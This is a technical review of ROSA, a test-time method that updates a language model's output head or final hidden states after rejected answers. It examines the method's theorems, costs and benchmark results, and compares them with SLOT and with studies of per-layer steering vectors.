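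Either way, an update can help only by changing the probabilities of responses that nobody has rejected yet. It should help somewhat on average. If the model samples its answers from π, the gradients s average to zero over all possible responses, because the probabilities always add up to one. The average gradient over wrong responses therefore points opposite to the average over correct ones. Moving against the gradients of wrong responses raises the total probability of the correct ones, at least to first order and when the gradients have similar lengths.

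A single rejection is a noisy sample of that average, and the useful part shrinks as the model's chance of success falls. If the model never solves a problem, it has no correct responses to make more likely, and the updates from its failures average to zero. This fits Wei and colleagues' acknowledgment that ROSA is less effective on tasks that depend heavily on knowledge from pretraining.

They also tried two ways to get a clearer signal. In one, the model writes four answers per turn, and if all are wrong, the program averages the four updates. In the other, GPT-5.2 grades each step of the reasoning, and the update applies only to the flawed step. If that step has 30 tokens, a fall of 0.63 is about 0.02 per token, compared with 0.001 for a 500-token answer.

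Dividing by ‖s‖² makes the change in the hidden state larger when the signal is weak or when contributions from different positions cancel. In the three-token example, rejecting A followed by C nearly cancelled the shift's effect on A. A fixed step size would give a short vector here, but the solver lengthens it until the response as a whole loses the required log-probability. At β = 1, the shift has a length of 1.3 for A alone and 2.8 for A followed by C, while the hidden states themselves have a length of 2. The shift for A followed by C points roughly towards B, which lies between the two rejected tokens.

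### What the head adapter reads at first

The rank-one adapter behaves differently from the full head update, at least on the first rejection. Wei and colleagues do not state its starting values. Under the usual LoRA initialisation, b starts at zero and a starts with random values. The gradient for a is then zero, because a has no effect on the logits as long as b is zero, so the first rejection changes only b:

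b = −η Σₜ (a·hₜ)(eₜ − pₜ)

For a single rejected token, the logits in another context with final hidden state h′ change by

first step of the adapter: Δz′ = −η (a·h)(a·h′)(e − p)

In the full head update, the corresponding factor is the similarity h·h′. Here the program projects each hidden state onto one random direction, so contexts with similar projections get similar changes even if their hidden states otherwise have little in common.

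In the three-token example, A is rejected at h = (2, 0), and the update lowers its probability there from 0.554 to 0.364. A full head update that does this has no effect at (0, 2), where A has a probability of 0.085. An adapter update that produces the same drop does have an effect at (0, 2), and its direction depends on a. If a is (0.6, 0.8), a · h is 1.2 in the first context and 1.6 in the second, and A's probability in the second falls to 0.039. If a is (0.6, −0.8), a · h is −1.6 in the second context, and rejecting A roughly doubles its probability there, to 0.172.

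Such reversals are common for random directions. If the entries of a come from a normal distribution, the probability that the two readings have opposite signs is the angle between h and h′ divided by 180 degrees. When the hidden states are 60 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.5), this happens a third of the time.

Reversals are rarer if the final hidden states share a large common component. In that case, the first update and a full head update both act much like a fixed offset to each token's logit. The offset lowers the logits of tokens that the rejected answer used more often than the model predicted and raises the logits of those it used less often.

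From the second rejection on, both vectors change, and a can turn towards the relevant hidden states. ROSA's head mode is therefore less sensitive to context at first than a full head update would be. A result for this adapter is weak evidence of how well an unrestricted change to W would work.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wei and colleagues measure progress by the KL divergence KL(π_u ‖ π), where π_u is an ideal policy that represents what the user wants. According to a formula in their proof, an exact update after a rejection changes this divergence by

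log Z + π_u(y)/β

Every rejection is guaranteed to bring the policy closer to the ideal policy π_u if two conditions hold. The update must be exact, so that the new policy equals the target π̃, and the rejection must be reliable, meaning that the ideal policy would never give the rejected response (π_u(y) = 0). The only remaining term is then log Z, which is negative.

The gain is −log Z, or about cπ(y) when π(y) is small. At β = 1, rejecting a response with a probability of 0.3 gives a gain of 0.21, while rejecting the 500-token answer with a probability of 10⁻²³ gives a gain of about 6 × 10⁻²⁴. If the user sometimes rejects good answers, the second term counteracts the first. For a long answer at β = 1, the update then helps only if the answer's probability under π_u is less than 0.63 times its probability under the model.

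The paper originally stated the theorem with a different gain, of at least π_u(y)/β. The proof got this bound by setting the reward to +1, but the algorithm stops at a reward of +1 and updates only after a reward of −1.

A further theorem sums the gains over several turns, and Wei and colleagues conclude that the policy converges towards the user's preference. They do not discuss a limit of the exact target, which is that it never changes the ratio between the probabilities of two responses that nobody has rejected. After any number of reliable rejections, the policy can at best equal the original one restricted to acceptable responses, and the rejections provide no information about which of these the user prefers. Even this would take an impractically large number of turns if the model could write wrong answers in 10²⁰ different ways.

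Real updates are approximate, so the last theorem subtracts an error term for the linear approximation. This term is at most (L/2)‖Δθ‖² per turn, where L limits how quickly the gradient of log π can change. Wei and colleagues argue that the error stays small because π(y) is typically small, which keeps Δθ small, but π(y) cancels out of the solution for Δθ. A less probable response therefore has a smaller guaranteed gain and about the same error, so the bound guarantees nothing useful for long answers, which are usually very improbable. Wei and colleagues concede that their experiments don't establish that the theorem's conditions hold at every update.

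All these results also assume that the prompt x stays the same. In the experiments, x grows every turn because the program adds the rejected answer and the feedback message, so the next attempt starts from different hidden states. A shift carries over to these states unchanged, while the head adapter's effect depends on a·h′ in the new context.

Vague feedback can also cause trouble. In *Words & Weights*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the same form of target policy but also rewrite the user's feedback into a clearer instruction before the next attempt. When they ran Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems for ten turns, updating only the weights with ROSA raised accuracy at first, but the gains then levelled off. Accuracy rose again when they froze the weights after turn 5 and improved the prompt instead. They attribute the plateau to overfitting to ambiguous prompts, but switching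 from prompts to weights also helped, which suggests that the gains from either method level off when it is used alone.

### SLOT, a shift without feedback

ROSA's final-state shift comes from *SLOT* (Sample-specific Language Model Optimization at Test-time). SLOT computes its vector δ from the prompt alone, before the model answers.

The program runs the prompt through the model once and stores the final hidden states. It starts with δ at zero and adjusts it so that adding δ to the hidden state at every position makes the model give a higher probability to each next token of the prompt. This usually takes three steps with the AdamW optimiser at a learning rate of 0.01. Each step needs only the stored states and the head because the body doesn't change. The program then adds δ at every position of the answer and discards it before the next prompt.

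SLOT limits how far the hidden state moves, whereas ROSA sets the change in the probability of one response and lets the length of the vector vary. SLOT uses AdamW, whose first step moves every entry of δ by about the learning rate, in whichever direction lowers the loss, almost regardless of the gradient's size. After three steps, the limit is about 0.03 per entry, and the effect on the probabilities can vary from prompt to prompt.

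The SLOT researchers computed Wδ for Qwen2.5-7B after five steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to see which tokens' logits δ raised. Words such as "reasoning", "think" and "thinking" rose most. The marker that ends the text fell most, and digits and words such as "should", "will" and "can" also fell. The researchers suggest that δ makes the model reason for longer by delaying the end of the answer. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 57.5% to 66.2%.

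A simpler explanation for this list is the training objective. The gradient raises the probability of tokens that occur in the prompt more often than the model predicts and lowers the probability of those that occur less often. The prompts included a template with an instruction to reason before answering, so the text that δ learned to predict probably contained words about reasoning. The end marker doesn't occur inside a prompt, so the gradient lowers any probability the model gives it there. Both changes happen to suit mathematics problems, but the method doesn't check whether they lead to a correct answer.

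A vector of d numbers can improve mathematics scores just by making answers longer and more careful, without any information about which answers were wrong. To measure how much of ROSA's gain comes from the rejection itself, an experiment could apply shifts of the same magnitude in random or reversed directions.

### Time and memory

Wei and colleagues measured average time per turn and peak memory on four models. They do not say which of the two updates they used for these measurements.

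| Model | Generating an answer (s) | Updating (s) | Peak memory, generating (GB) | Peak memory, updating (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 8.0 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.9 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.7 | 23.3 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.7 | 28.4 | 51.9 | 58.6 |

An update takes about as long as writing the answer, so a turn with an update takes roughly twice as long as one without. On average, problems took about 1.8 times as long with the head update as without it for Qwen3-0.6B, and 1.9 times as long for Qwen3-32B. Averaging over four answers per turn raised the figure for the 0.6B model to about 6.9. For a given amount of time, ROSA could be less accurate than the unmodified model early in a conversation, but it became more accurate later.

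Much of this time looks avoidable. With a single response, the solution requires one gradient and no iterative solver, and for changes at the last layer the program can reuse the stored final hidden states, as SLOT does. Five SLOT steps added only 8% to the time Qwen2.5-7B took to answer 30 GSM8K questions. In their own comparison, however, Wei and colleagues report that SLOT took about eight times as long as the unmodified model, so the added time evidently depends heavily on the implementation and set-up.

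They propose running the update while the user reads the answer and writes a reply, so that the user doesn't notice the delay. The user hasn't yet accepted or rejected the answer at that point, but the vector s/‖s‖² doesn't depend on the verdict, so the program could compute it in advance and multiply it by −c if the user rejects the answer.

The extra memory is between 5.5 and 7.4 GB in all four models, even though the largest has 16 times as many parameters as the smallest. Arrays with one number per vocabulary token at every position would explain this, since the four models have vocabularies of similar size. But on the 32-billion-parameter model, Wei and colleagues report that the head update increases memory by 0.7 GB, from 94.2 to 94.9 GB, and they do not explain the difference. They describe the extra memory as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.4 GB increase for a model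 with 0.6 billion parameters, almost 50% more than generation needs.

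## Which worked better when the two were compared directly?

Neither was clearly better. Wei and colleagues ran ROSA with head updates and with shifts to the final hidden state, using the same models and benchmarks. Both versions raised accuracy by nearly 11 percentage points on average over the unmodified model, and the hidden-state version gained about a tenth of a point more.

The main comparison covers five open models, two with around half a billion parameters and three with seven or eight billion, on seven benchmarks. MATH contains high-school competition problems, and MATH-500 is a selection of 500 from its test set. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and SuperGPQA contains graduate-level questions. MT-AIME24 and MT-MATH100 contain competition mathematics problems translated into other languages. HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks with tests that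 run the model's code.

The model had up to ten attempts at each problem, and the conversation ended as soon as the checker accepted an answer. "Accuracy" here means the share of problems solved within ten attempts, which can be far higher than the chance that any single answer is right.

Neither update can affect the first attempt, because there is no feedback to learn from until the model fails. Wei and colleagues also report the share of initial failures that the model later corrected, which can be combined with the final score to calculate how many problems it solved at the first attempt. On MATH, Qwen3-8B solved 213 problems at the first attempt both with and without ROSA. In the other nine attempts, it solved 116 more with head updates and 66 more without any update. These counts assume that the test used 500 of the 5,000 problems in the full test set, as suggested by the main table,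 where every MATH score is a multiple of 0.2%.

### The scores

The table gives accuracy in per cent with the plain right-or-wrong reward.

| Model | Update | MATH | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux | SuperGPQA | MT-AIME24 | MT-MATH100 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | none | 13.4 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 15.4 | 31.1 |
| | head | 30.4 | 28.0 | 9.1 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 22.8 | 37.2 |
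| | shift | 25.4 | 25.0 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 20.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | none | 25.0 | 26.0 | 18.6 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 31.3 | 41.5 |
| | head | 50.2 | 51.6 | 33.4 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 56.6 | 45.7 |
| | shift | 50.8 | 50.6 | 36.0 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 51.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 47.0 | 49.4 | 45.4 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 60.3 | 57.9 |
| | head | 63.4 | 62.4 | 62.2 | 37.3 | 27.1 | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| | shift | 64.4 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 36.3 | 26.8 | 72.3 | 64.2 |
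| Qwen3-8B | none | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.4 | 27.6 | 30.4 | 74.7 | 78.0 |
| | head | 65.8 | 72.8 | 67.3 | 36.1 | 40.2 | 85.2 | 81.7 |
| | shift | 65.8 | 66.2 | 68.4 | 37.7 | 42.3 | 86.9 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | none | 5.2 | 7.2 | 30.5 | 10.4 | 4.7 | 17.4 | 25.0 |
| | head | 7.8 | 18.4 | 41.1 | 20.5 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 39.0 |
| | shift | 8.4 | 18.2 | 42.2 | 21.3 | 7.3 | 23.9 | 38.4 |

Updating the hidden states scored higher in 22 of the 35 pairings and updating the head in 12, with one tie. Half of the gaps were one point or less.

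The shift's lead was clearest on MMLU-Redux, where it scored higher than the head for all five models, by 2.4 points on average. This benchmark accounts for the shift's whole average lead, because the head was ahead by about 0.2 points over the other 30 pairings. The shift led for only three of the five models on SuperGPQA, which is also multiple-choice. The format alone therefore may not explain the MMLU-Redux result, even though the shift lowers the score of the rejected answer letter in every context.

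The results on mathematics are inconsistent. On MATH-500, updating the head scored higher for four of the five models, with an average lead of 2.0 points across all five. On MATH, the source of those 500 problems, shifting the hidden states scored higher for three models and tied on a fourth. If the location of the update mattered for mathematics, the results should agree more closely, since both benchmarks contain the same kind of problem.

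Two of the head's largest leads look like luck. Qwen3-8B scored 72.8% on MATH-500 with the head and 66.2% with the shift, and Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 30.4% and 25.4% on MATH. Wei and colleagues also ran the head update with graded rewards from a second language model, which raised accuracy in all of the 35 cases except these two. The head's scores with the plain reward were therefore probably unusually high in these two cases. With the head, Qwen3-8B also scored seven points higher on MATH-500 than on MATH, while its two scores with the shift were within half a point of each other.

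The results were just as close for Qwen3-32B, a larger model tested on four of the benchmarks. On MATH, the head scored 87.8% and the shift 87.4%, compared with 76.4% for the unmodified model. The shift led by 0.9 points on MMLU-Redux and 1.1 on MT-AIME24, and both scored 87.8% on HumanEval.

Wei and colleagues also tested the five smaller models on three other benchmarks. On GPQA-diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, the shift scored about one point higher than the head for all five models. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, the head scored higher for two models, the shift scored higher for one, and the two methods tied for the other two. On M-IMO, a set of translated olympiad problems, the shift scored higher for three models, the head scored higher for one, and they tied for one.

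GPQA-diamond is also the only benchmark on which either update lowered accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B scored 12.2% unmodified, 9.1% with the head updated and 10.5% with the hidden states shifted. The larger drop is about six questions, which could easily be chance. Qwen3-8B improved on the same hard science questions, from 41.2% to 69.1% with the head update and 70.3% with the shift, which is evidence against blaming the smaller model's drop on ROSA's acknowledged weakness on knowledge-heavy tasks.

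They also varied the message that follows a wrong answer, using Qwen3-0.6B on MATH.

| Message after a wrong answer | Head | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Default: wrong, rethink and try another way | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| "Incorrect" | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| A gentler suggestion to review the steps | 52.6 | 51.6 |

Updating the head scores higher with the gentler message, so changing the wording can reverse which method does better. The shift's scores vary less across the three messages, but with 500 problems per score, this is weak evidence that the shift is less sensitive to wording. Wei and colleagues compare all six scores with a single result for the unmodified model, 25.0%, and conclude that ROSA's gain doesn't depend on the wording. To show that, they would also need the unmodified model's accuracy with the other two messages.

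### How much of this is noise?

If the two updates were equally good and each pairing were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 12 would occur about 12% of the time. Adding the 32B model and the three extra benchmarks makes the split 33 to 16 with five ties, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the pairings are not independent, since several benchmarks draw on the same problems, and some of the scores are hard to explain. Otherwise, the larger comparison would be decent evidence that the shift has a small advantage.

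HumanEval has 164 tasks, so the score from a single run must be a multiple of 1/164, or about 0.61%. The scores for the unmodified models and for the head fit this, apart from small rounding differences, but none of the five shift scores in the main table do. For example, Qwen3-0.6B's score of 47.27% would mean 77.5 solved tasks. The shift scores could be averages over several runs, although the paper doesn't describe any such averaging, or they could come from a different number of tasks or contain errors. If they are averages and the head scores are single runs, the comparison is uneven.

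Most of the GPQA-diamond scores have the same problem. The shift led in nine of the ten pairings on HumanEval and GPQA-diamond, not counting the 32B model. Without these two benchmarks, the overall count is 24 to 15 with four ties, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about 20% of the time.

Because the benchmarks are small, a single gap between the two updates is limited evidence. Suppose that on a fifth of the problems, only one of the two updates finds a solution within ten attempts. With 500 problems, the difference in accuracy then has a standard error of 2.0 points, so a gap below about four points could easily be due to chance. On AIME25, solving one more problem raises accuracy by 3.3 points.

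If the test used all 3,000 questions of MMLU-Redux, the standard error would be 0.8 points, and the shift's 5.1-point lead with Qwen2.5-7B would be well beyond chance. That lead is the best single piece of evidence for the shift. But the score behind it, 67.31%, has the same problem as the HumanEval scores, because it would require 2,019.3 correct answers out of 3,000, which is not a whole number.

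Repeating a run with different random seeds measures noise more directly. The main table has one score per setting and no measure of spread, but in their follow-up, *Words & Weights*, Wei and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on MATH with five seeds. ROSA averaged 62.2% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and the unmodified model averaged 50.0% with a standard deviation of 5.3. ROSA's 12-point average gain is therefore unlikely to be luck, although a single run of the unmodified model can easily be five points from its average.

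If ROSA's spread of 0.9 points applied to every setting, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 1.3 points and would exceed 2.5 points about one time in twenty. About two of the 35 gaps in the main table would then be that large, but seven are. Updating the head scores higher in four of them, and shifting the hidden states scores higher in three. Either the location of the update matters in some settings, in a direction that nobody can yet predict, or the spread is larger in other settings than it was for Qwen3-8B on MATH. Smaller benchmarks and less capable models could both make it larger.

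Differences between the two papers are larger still. The follow-up reports 66.2% for ROSA with Qwen3-0.6B on MATH, where the first paper reports 50.2% for the head and 50.8% for the shift. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the follow-up reports 60.8%, compared with 72.8% for the head and 66.2% for the shift in the first paper. The unmodified DeepSeek model scores 27.6% on MATH in the follow-up and 5.2% in the first paper. The set-up evidently changed enough to move scores by 10 to 20 points. This doesn't invalidate comparisons within either paper, but a one-point gap between the head and the shift could easily depend on details of the set-up.

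### The update rule and the reward mattered more than the location

Wei and colleagues compared ROSA with several other methods on MATH with Qwen3-0.6B, allowing each at most ten attempts or samples per problem.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No update | 25.0 |
| Plain policy-gradient step | 26.2 |
| Best of ten responses | 36.4 |
| Reflexion: the model writes a critique of its failed answer | 39.2 |
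| SLOT: shift fitted to the prompt | 40.4 |
| TTRL: reinforcement learning on the model's own majority answer | 45.4 |
| ROSA, head | 50.2 |
| ROSA, shift | 50.8 |
| ROSA, head, graded reward from a language model | 52.2 |
| ROSA, average of four updates per turn | 52.6 |
| ROSA, feedback on each reasoning step | 60.4 |

The comparisons show that the location of a change is a poor guide to how well it will work. SLOT and ROSA's shift both add one vector to the final hidden state, yet their scores differ by more than ten points. The scores of ROSA's head and shift differ by only 0.6 points, although the two change quite different numbers. SLOT never uses the rejections, so the comparison with it does not isolate the effect of the update rule.

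The policy-gradient step gained only 1.2 points over the unmodified model, probably because of its step size. The gap between it and ROSA was smaller on Qwen3-8B, where the policy-gradient step reached 59.6% on MATH and ROSA reached 65.8% whether it updated the language-model head or the hidden states. Wei and colleagues do not say which parameters the policy-gradient step changed.

Better feedback also helped more than changing where the update was applied. Replacing the right-or-wrong reward with a graded one raised the head's accuracy by an average of 2.6 points over the 35 cases in the main table. Feedback on individual reasoning steps added ten points on MATH, though it came from GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than the one being corrected. The main comparison did not include the shift with the graded reward, so it is unknown whether the shift would gain as much.

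A problem with the runs on Qwen3-0.6B makes these gaps less certain. Before any update, ROSA is identical to the unmodified model and gets the same prompt, so the two should solve about the same number of problems on the first attempt, as they do for most models. For Qwen3-0.6B, the published figures imply that the unmodified model solved 46 of 500 MATH problems on the first attempt, while the ROSA run that updated the head solved 13. On MATH-500 the numbers are 50 and 3. These differences are far too large to be chance. The policy-gradient run solved 47 on MATH, about the same as the unmodified model.

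ROSA's runs on this model therefore probably used different settings from the others. The program may have sampled tokens more randomly, which would make each attempt less accurate but the ten attempts more varied. When a checker stops at the first success, this variety can raise the final score even if the updates do nothing. A tighter limit on response length would also lower the first-attempt score. Because Wei and colleagues report corrections only for the head, readers cannot check whether the shift's runs started from the same point.

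The two locations were compared directly only on problems with a checkable answer. Among the remaining tests was OSWorld, where a model operates a computer and gets a single reward at the end. Head updates raised a seven-billion-parameter model's success rate there from 13.2% to 16.7%. ROSA also raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, from 58.3% to 70.3%. In simulated conversations with 100 people, Qwen3-8B had to discover each person's preferences, and a language model rated its replies from 1 to 5. The average rating over ten turns rose from 3.78 to 4.40. The paper does not report which location was updated in the last two tests.

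### What success within ten attempts measures

In the mathematics runs, the checker reads only a final answer inside a LaTeX box and counts a response without one as wrong. In one example from Wei and colleagues, a small Qwen3 model had to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. It reached the correct answer, (3, π/2), at the first attempt both with and without ROSA. The checker rejected both responses, apparently because they broke off before the boxed answer. By the third attempt, the unmodified model's response was discussing whether the angle could be negative, while the updated model had got as far as writing out a final answer. The update may have helped the model finish its response, but the model had already solved the problem.

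Some of the scores suggest that such failures were common. MMLU-Redux questions normally come with four options, so guessing a random letter would get 25% right on the first attempt, and trying each letter in turn would solve every question by the fourth. Yet Qwen2.5-0.5B solved only 7.3% within ten attempts without updates, and 9.1% and 11.0% with the two updates. If the prompt included the options, the model's main difficulty must have been giving an answer the checker could read. The follow-up also acknowledges that Qwen3-8B's baseline on MATH is below the official figure, and attributes this to a simple prompt without worked examples.

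A shift can improve the format of answers without any feedback about correctness. The *SLOT* experiments on GSM8K measured format and correctness separately, and both scores rose as the number of optimisation steps increased from zero to five. Finding out whether ROSA's two updates affect reasoning differently would require scoring format separately in the same way, or using a checker that accepts a correct answer anywhere in the text.

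The experiments also lack a comparison with the unmodified model's chance of success in ten independent tries, each starting from the original prompt. Instead, the unmodified model saw all its rejected answers and the complaints about them, which may have led it to repeat its mistakes or doubt correct answers. Qwen3-0.6B solved 9.2% of MATH problems at the first attempt. If every problem had that chance of success, ten independent tries would solve 62%. The real figure must be lower, because some problems are much harder than others, but it could be well above the 25% that the model reached in conversation.

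The "best of ten" result of 36.4% would be this figure if the checker picked the best response, but Wei and colleagues do not explain how they chose it. In the follow-up, Qwen3-8B reached 67.8% on MATH by writing 16 independent answers and taking the most common one, compared with 62.2% for ROSA. A correct answer can only win the vote if it appears at least once, so the independent tries included a correct answer for at least 67.8% of the problems. That took 16 tries instead of ten, but voting doesn't require a checker that knows the solution. Much of ROSA's gain over the unmodified model may therefore come from undoing the harm that the conversation does.

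The random shifts of equal size proposed earlier, along with random changes to the head adapter, would test this. If these raised accuracy almost as much as the computed changes, the benefit would come mainly from making the attempts more varied. That would help explain why the head and the shift score about the same, since either can add variety.

A fair comparison would also start both updates from the same failed first answers. In the published runs, many of the successes came before the first update, so any luck at that stage adds noise unrelated to either method. If the two updates have different outcomes on a fifth of the problems, distinguishing a one-point difference from chance takes about 8,000 problems for each update. The full MATH test set, run with two seeds, would be enough.

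## What does a change at the last layer do that a change deeper in the model does not?

A fixed vector added at the last layer makes the same tokens more likely at every position. In the best-studied case, most of its benefit came from the first word of each answer. When the vector is added at an earlier layer, the remaining layers can make its effect depend on context, which usually raises accuracy more. The evidence comes from experiments that train steering vectors with reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of mathematics problems. Wei and colleagues could not observe the difference between early and late changes because both of ROSA's updates act after the last layer.

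### One vector per layer

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights of seven models and added one trainable vector to the output of each layer. This vector is called a bias because the layer adds it whatever the input. Each model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program rewarded those with the correct answer in a LaTeX box. The researchers also trained the same models with all their weights trainable. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks.

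| Model | No training | One vector per layer | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

In six of the seven models, the vectors came within about a point of full training. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning, where they recovered about 70% of the gain. For Qwen2.5-14B, the vectors contain 245,000 numbers in total, compared with 14.7 billion weights, and the optimiser's memory use fell from 13.8 GB to 240 KB.

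On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B reached 74.7% with the vectors and 77.3% with full training, which here means the researchers' own runs. For the same kind of model, Sinii and colleagues also list 81.4% after another team's reinforcement learning and 88.1% after distillation from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The vectors therefore matched one training recipe on one kind of task, not the best result possible from changing the weights.

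### One vector at a time

Vectors trained together can depend on one another, so we can't tell from their joint success what any single layer contributes. In the follow-up *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained one vector at one layer, left everything else unchanged, and repeated this for every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training step used 128 problems with 16 solutions each. They subtracted each problem's average reward from the reward of each of its solutions, so if 4 of the 16 were correct, each correct one counted as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25.

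The last-layer vector is added just before the final normalisation, so apart from that rescaling step it is a final-state shift. The table shows average accuracy on the same six benchmarks under sampling, which draws each token according to the model's probabilities, and greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

| Trained part | Qwen, sampling | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampling | Llama, greedy |
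|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| All the weights | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

With sampling, the last-layer vector closed 51% of the gap between the untrained and fully trained Qwen models, while the vector at the best single layer closed 87%. In Llama, the figures were 20% and 88%. The best layers are near the middle in Qwen and about a third of the way up in Llama, though choosing the best of about 30 scores slightly inflates their results. In Qwen, vectors at two layers shortly before the end reached only about 21% accuracy, well below the last layer. Sinii and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that weakens the vector's effect.

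Switching the untrained models from sampling to greedy decoding closes 36% of Qwen's gap and 67% of Llama's. Part of full training's gain under sampling therefore comes just from making the model pick unlikely tokens less often. In the greedy columns, the last-layer vector closes 66% of the gap in Qwen and almost none in Llama. The second-to-last layer's lead over the last in Qwen also shrinks, from 7.5 points under sampling to 0.9 under greedy decoding.

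A last-layer vector is badly suited to making a model more decisive, because that requires favouring whichever token leads in each context, and the vector favours the same tokens in every context. A head update could do it easily, since multiplying W by 2 doubles every logit, which is equivalent to halving the sampling temperature. A large enough multiple makes sampling practically greedy. In Llama, changing this one scale factor would raise accuracy from 11.7% to nearly 21.5%, whereas a trained last-layer vector of 4,096 numbers raised it to 14.7%. Sinii and colleagues did not train the head, so we can infer little from their last-layer results about what a head update could achieve.

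### "To" and "Step"

Sinii and colleagues multiplied the last-layer vector by the head to see which tokens' logits it raises. In Qwen, the closest match was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. They then measured how the vector changed token probabilities on 1,000 training problems. Although they added the vector at every position, the largest increases were for "To" as the first token of the answer. At later positions, "To" is usually so unlikely in context that raising its logit makes little difference.

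Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised the unmodified Qwen model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points with both sampling and greedy decoding, which is about 75% of the gain from the trained vector. The word probably helps because it begins sentences such as "To solve this problem, we first…", which lead the model to work through the steps.

A short formula shows how one word can matter this much, and where its influence ends. Let p(v) be the probability that an answer begins with token v, and A(v) the model's accuracy when it does. Then

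accuracy = Σᵥ p(v) A(v)

Changing only the opening changes the weights p(v) but leaves every A(v) the same, so accuracy cannot exceed that of the best opening. For the sampled Qwen model, starting with "To" gives about 25% accuracy and full training gives 43.8%, so the rest of the gain has to come from changes after the first word. Combining "To" with greedy decoding gives about 35%, also without training. That is roughly two thirds of the way from 14.3% to the best fully trained score of 46.0%.

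In Llama, the effect was similar but weaker. The last-layer vector best matched variants of "final" and "Step", though not closely (the highest cosine similarity was 0.12), and it mainly made "Step" more likely as the first token. Adding "Step" to the prompt improved the unmodified model, and with greedy decoding it worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbs later tokens because it cannot be limited to the first position. When they repeated the training on a different set of problems, "To" and "Step" were again the top tokens.

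The same test would work for ROSA. After a rejected answer, one could record the first token of the updated model's next attempt, then make the unmodified model begin with that token too. If accuracy rose about as much as with the update, the update's benefit would come mainly from changing the first token. That would help explain why the head and the shift scored alike, since either can change a single token.

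### What one more block adds

A vector at the second-to-last layer passes through one more block, first attention and then the feed-forward part, before reaching the head. Sinii and colleagues tested what each part contributes by inserting the trained vector at different points. If accuracy drops when the vector skips a part, that part must contribute to the gain.

In Qwen, inserting the vector after the whole block cut the benefit to about that of the last-layer vector. Inserting it between attention and the feed-forward part kept more than half the gain. The feed-forward part therefore accounts for much of what the extra block adds.

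Attention seemed to account for the rest of the gain, so they added the vector to the queries, keys or values of one attention head at a time. (An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer and is unrelated to the language-model head.) Changing the queries or keys, which determine the positions a token draws on, had little effect. Adding the vector to the values of one particular attention head was enough to restore the full gain.

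This does not mean that the vector changed how information moves between positions. The weights with which an attention head averages values add up to 1, so if the program adds the same vector s to two values a and b with weights 0.7 and 0.3, the result is

0.7(a + s) + 0.3(b + s) = 0.7a + 0.3b + s

The attention weights don't change the added vector, so the attention head in effect only multiplies it by a fixed matrix and passes it to the feed-forward part. This derivation ignores the normalisation before attention, but a further experiment supports it. A vector trained directly between attention and the feed-forward part reached 38.8%, slightly above the original's 36.9%.

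The result was less clear for Llama. Skipping attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single attention head accounted for the rest. But a vector trained after attention again did about as well as one trained before it (19.9% versus 20.1%), so attention is evidently not essential in Llama either.

The vector at Qwen's second-to-last layer still makes "To" more likely at the start, but it also affects later words. In one example it made "calculations" more likely instead of "solution", which may stop the model from ending too early. In others it raised the probability of line breaks and the markers that begin Python comments, where the model can set out its working. The feed-forward part, which the last-layer vector never passes through, can adapt these changes to the sentence.

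### Most layers push the final state in a similar direction

Sinii and colleagues also computed the average change that each layer's trained vector causes in the hidden state at the output of the last layer, and compared these changes between vectors. In Qwen, the changes from all layers except the last had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another. They formed two groups, one from roughly the first two thirds of the layers and one from the layers after that. The change from the last-layer vector had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others. In Llama, the last-layer vector also differed from the rest.

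A few layers above the point where an early vector enters, its measured effect is already nearly at right angles to the vector trained at that later layer, so the early vector does not simply turn into the later one as it travels up the model. The effects line up again only at the top.

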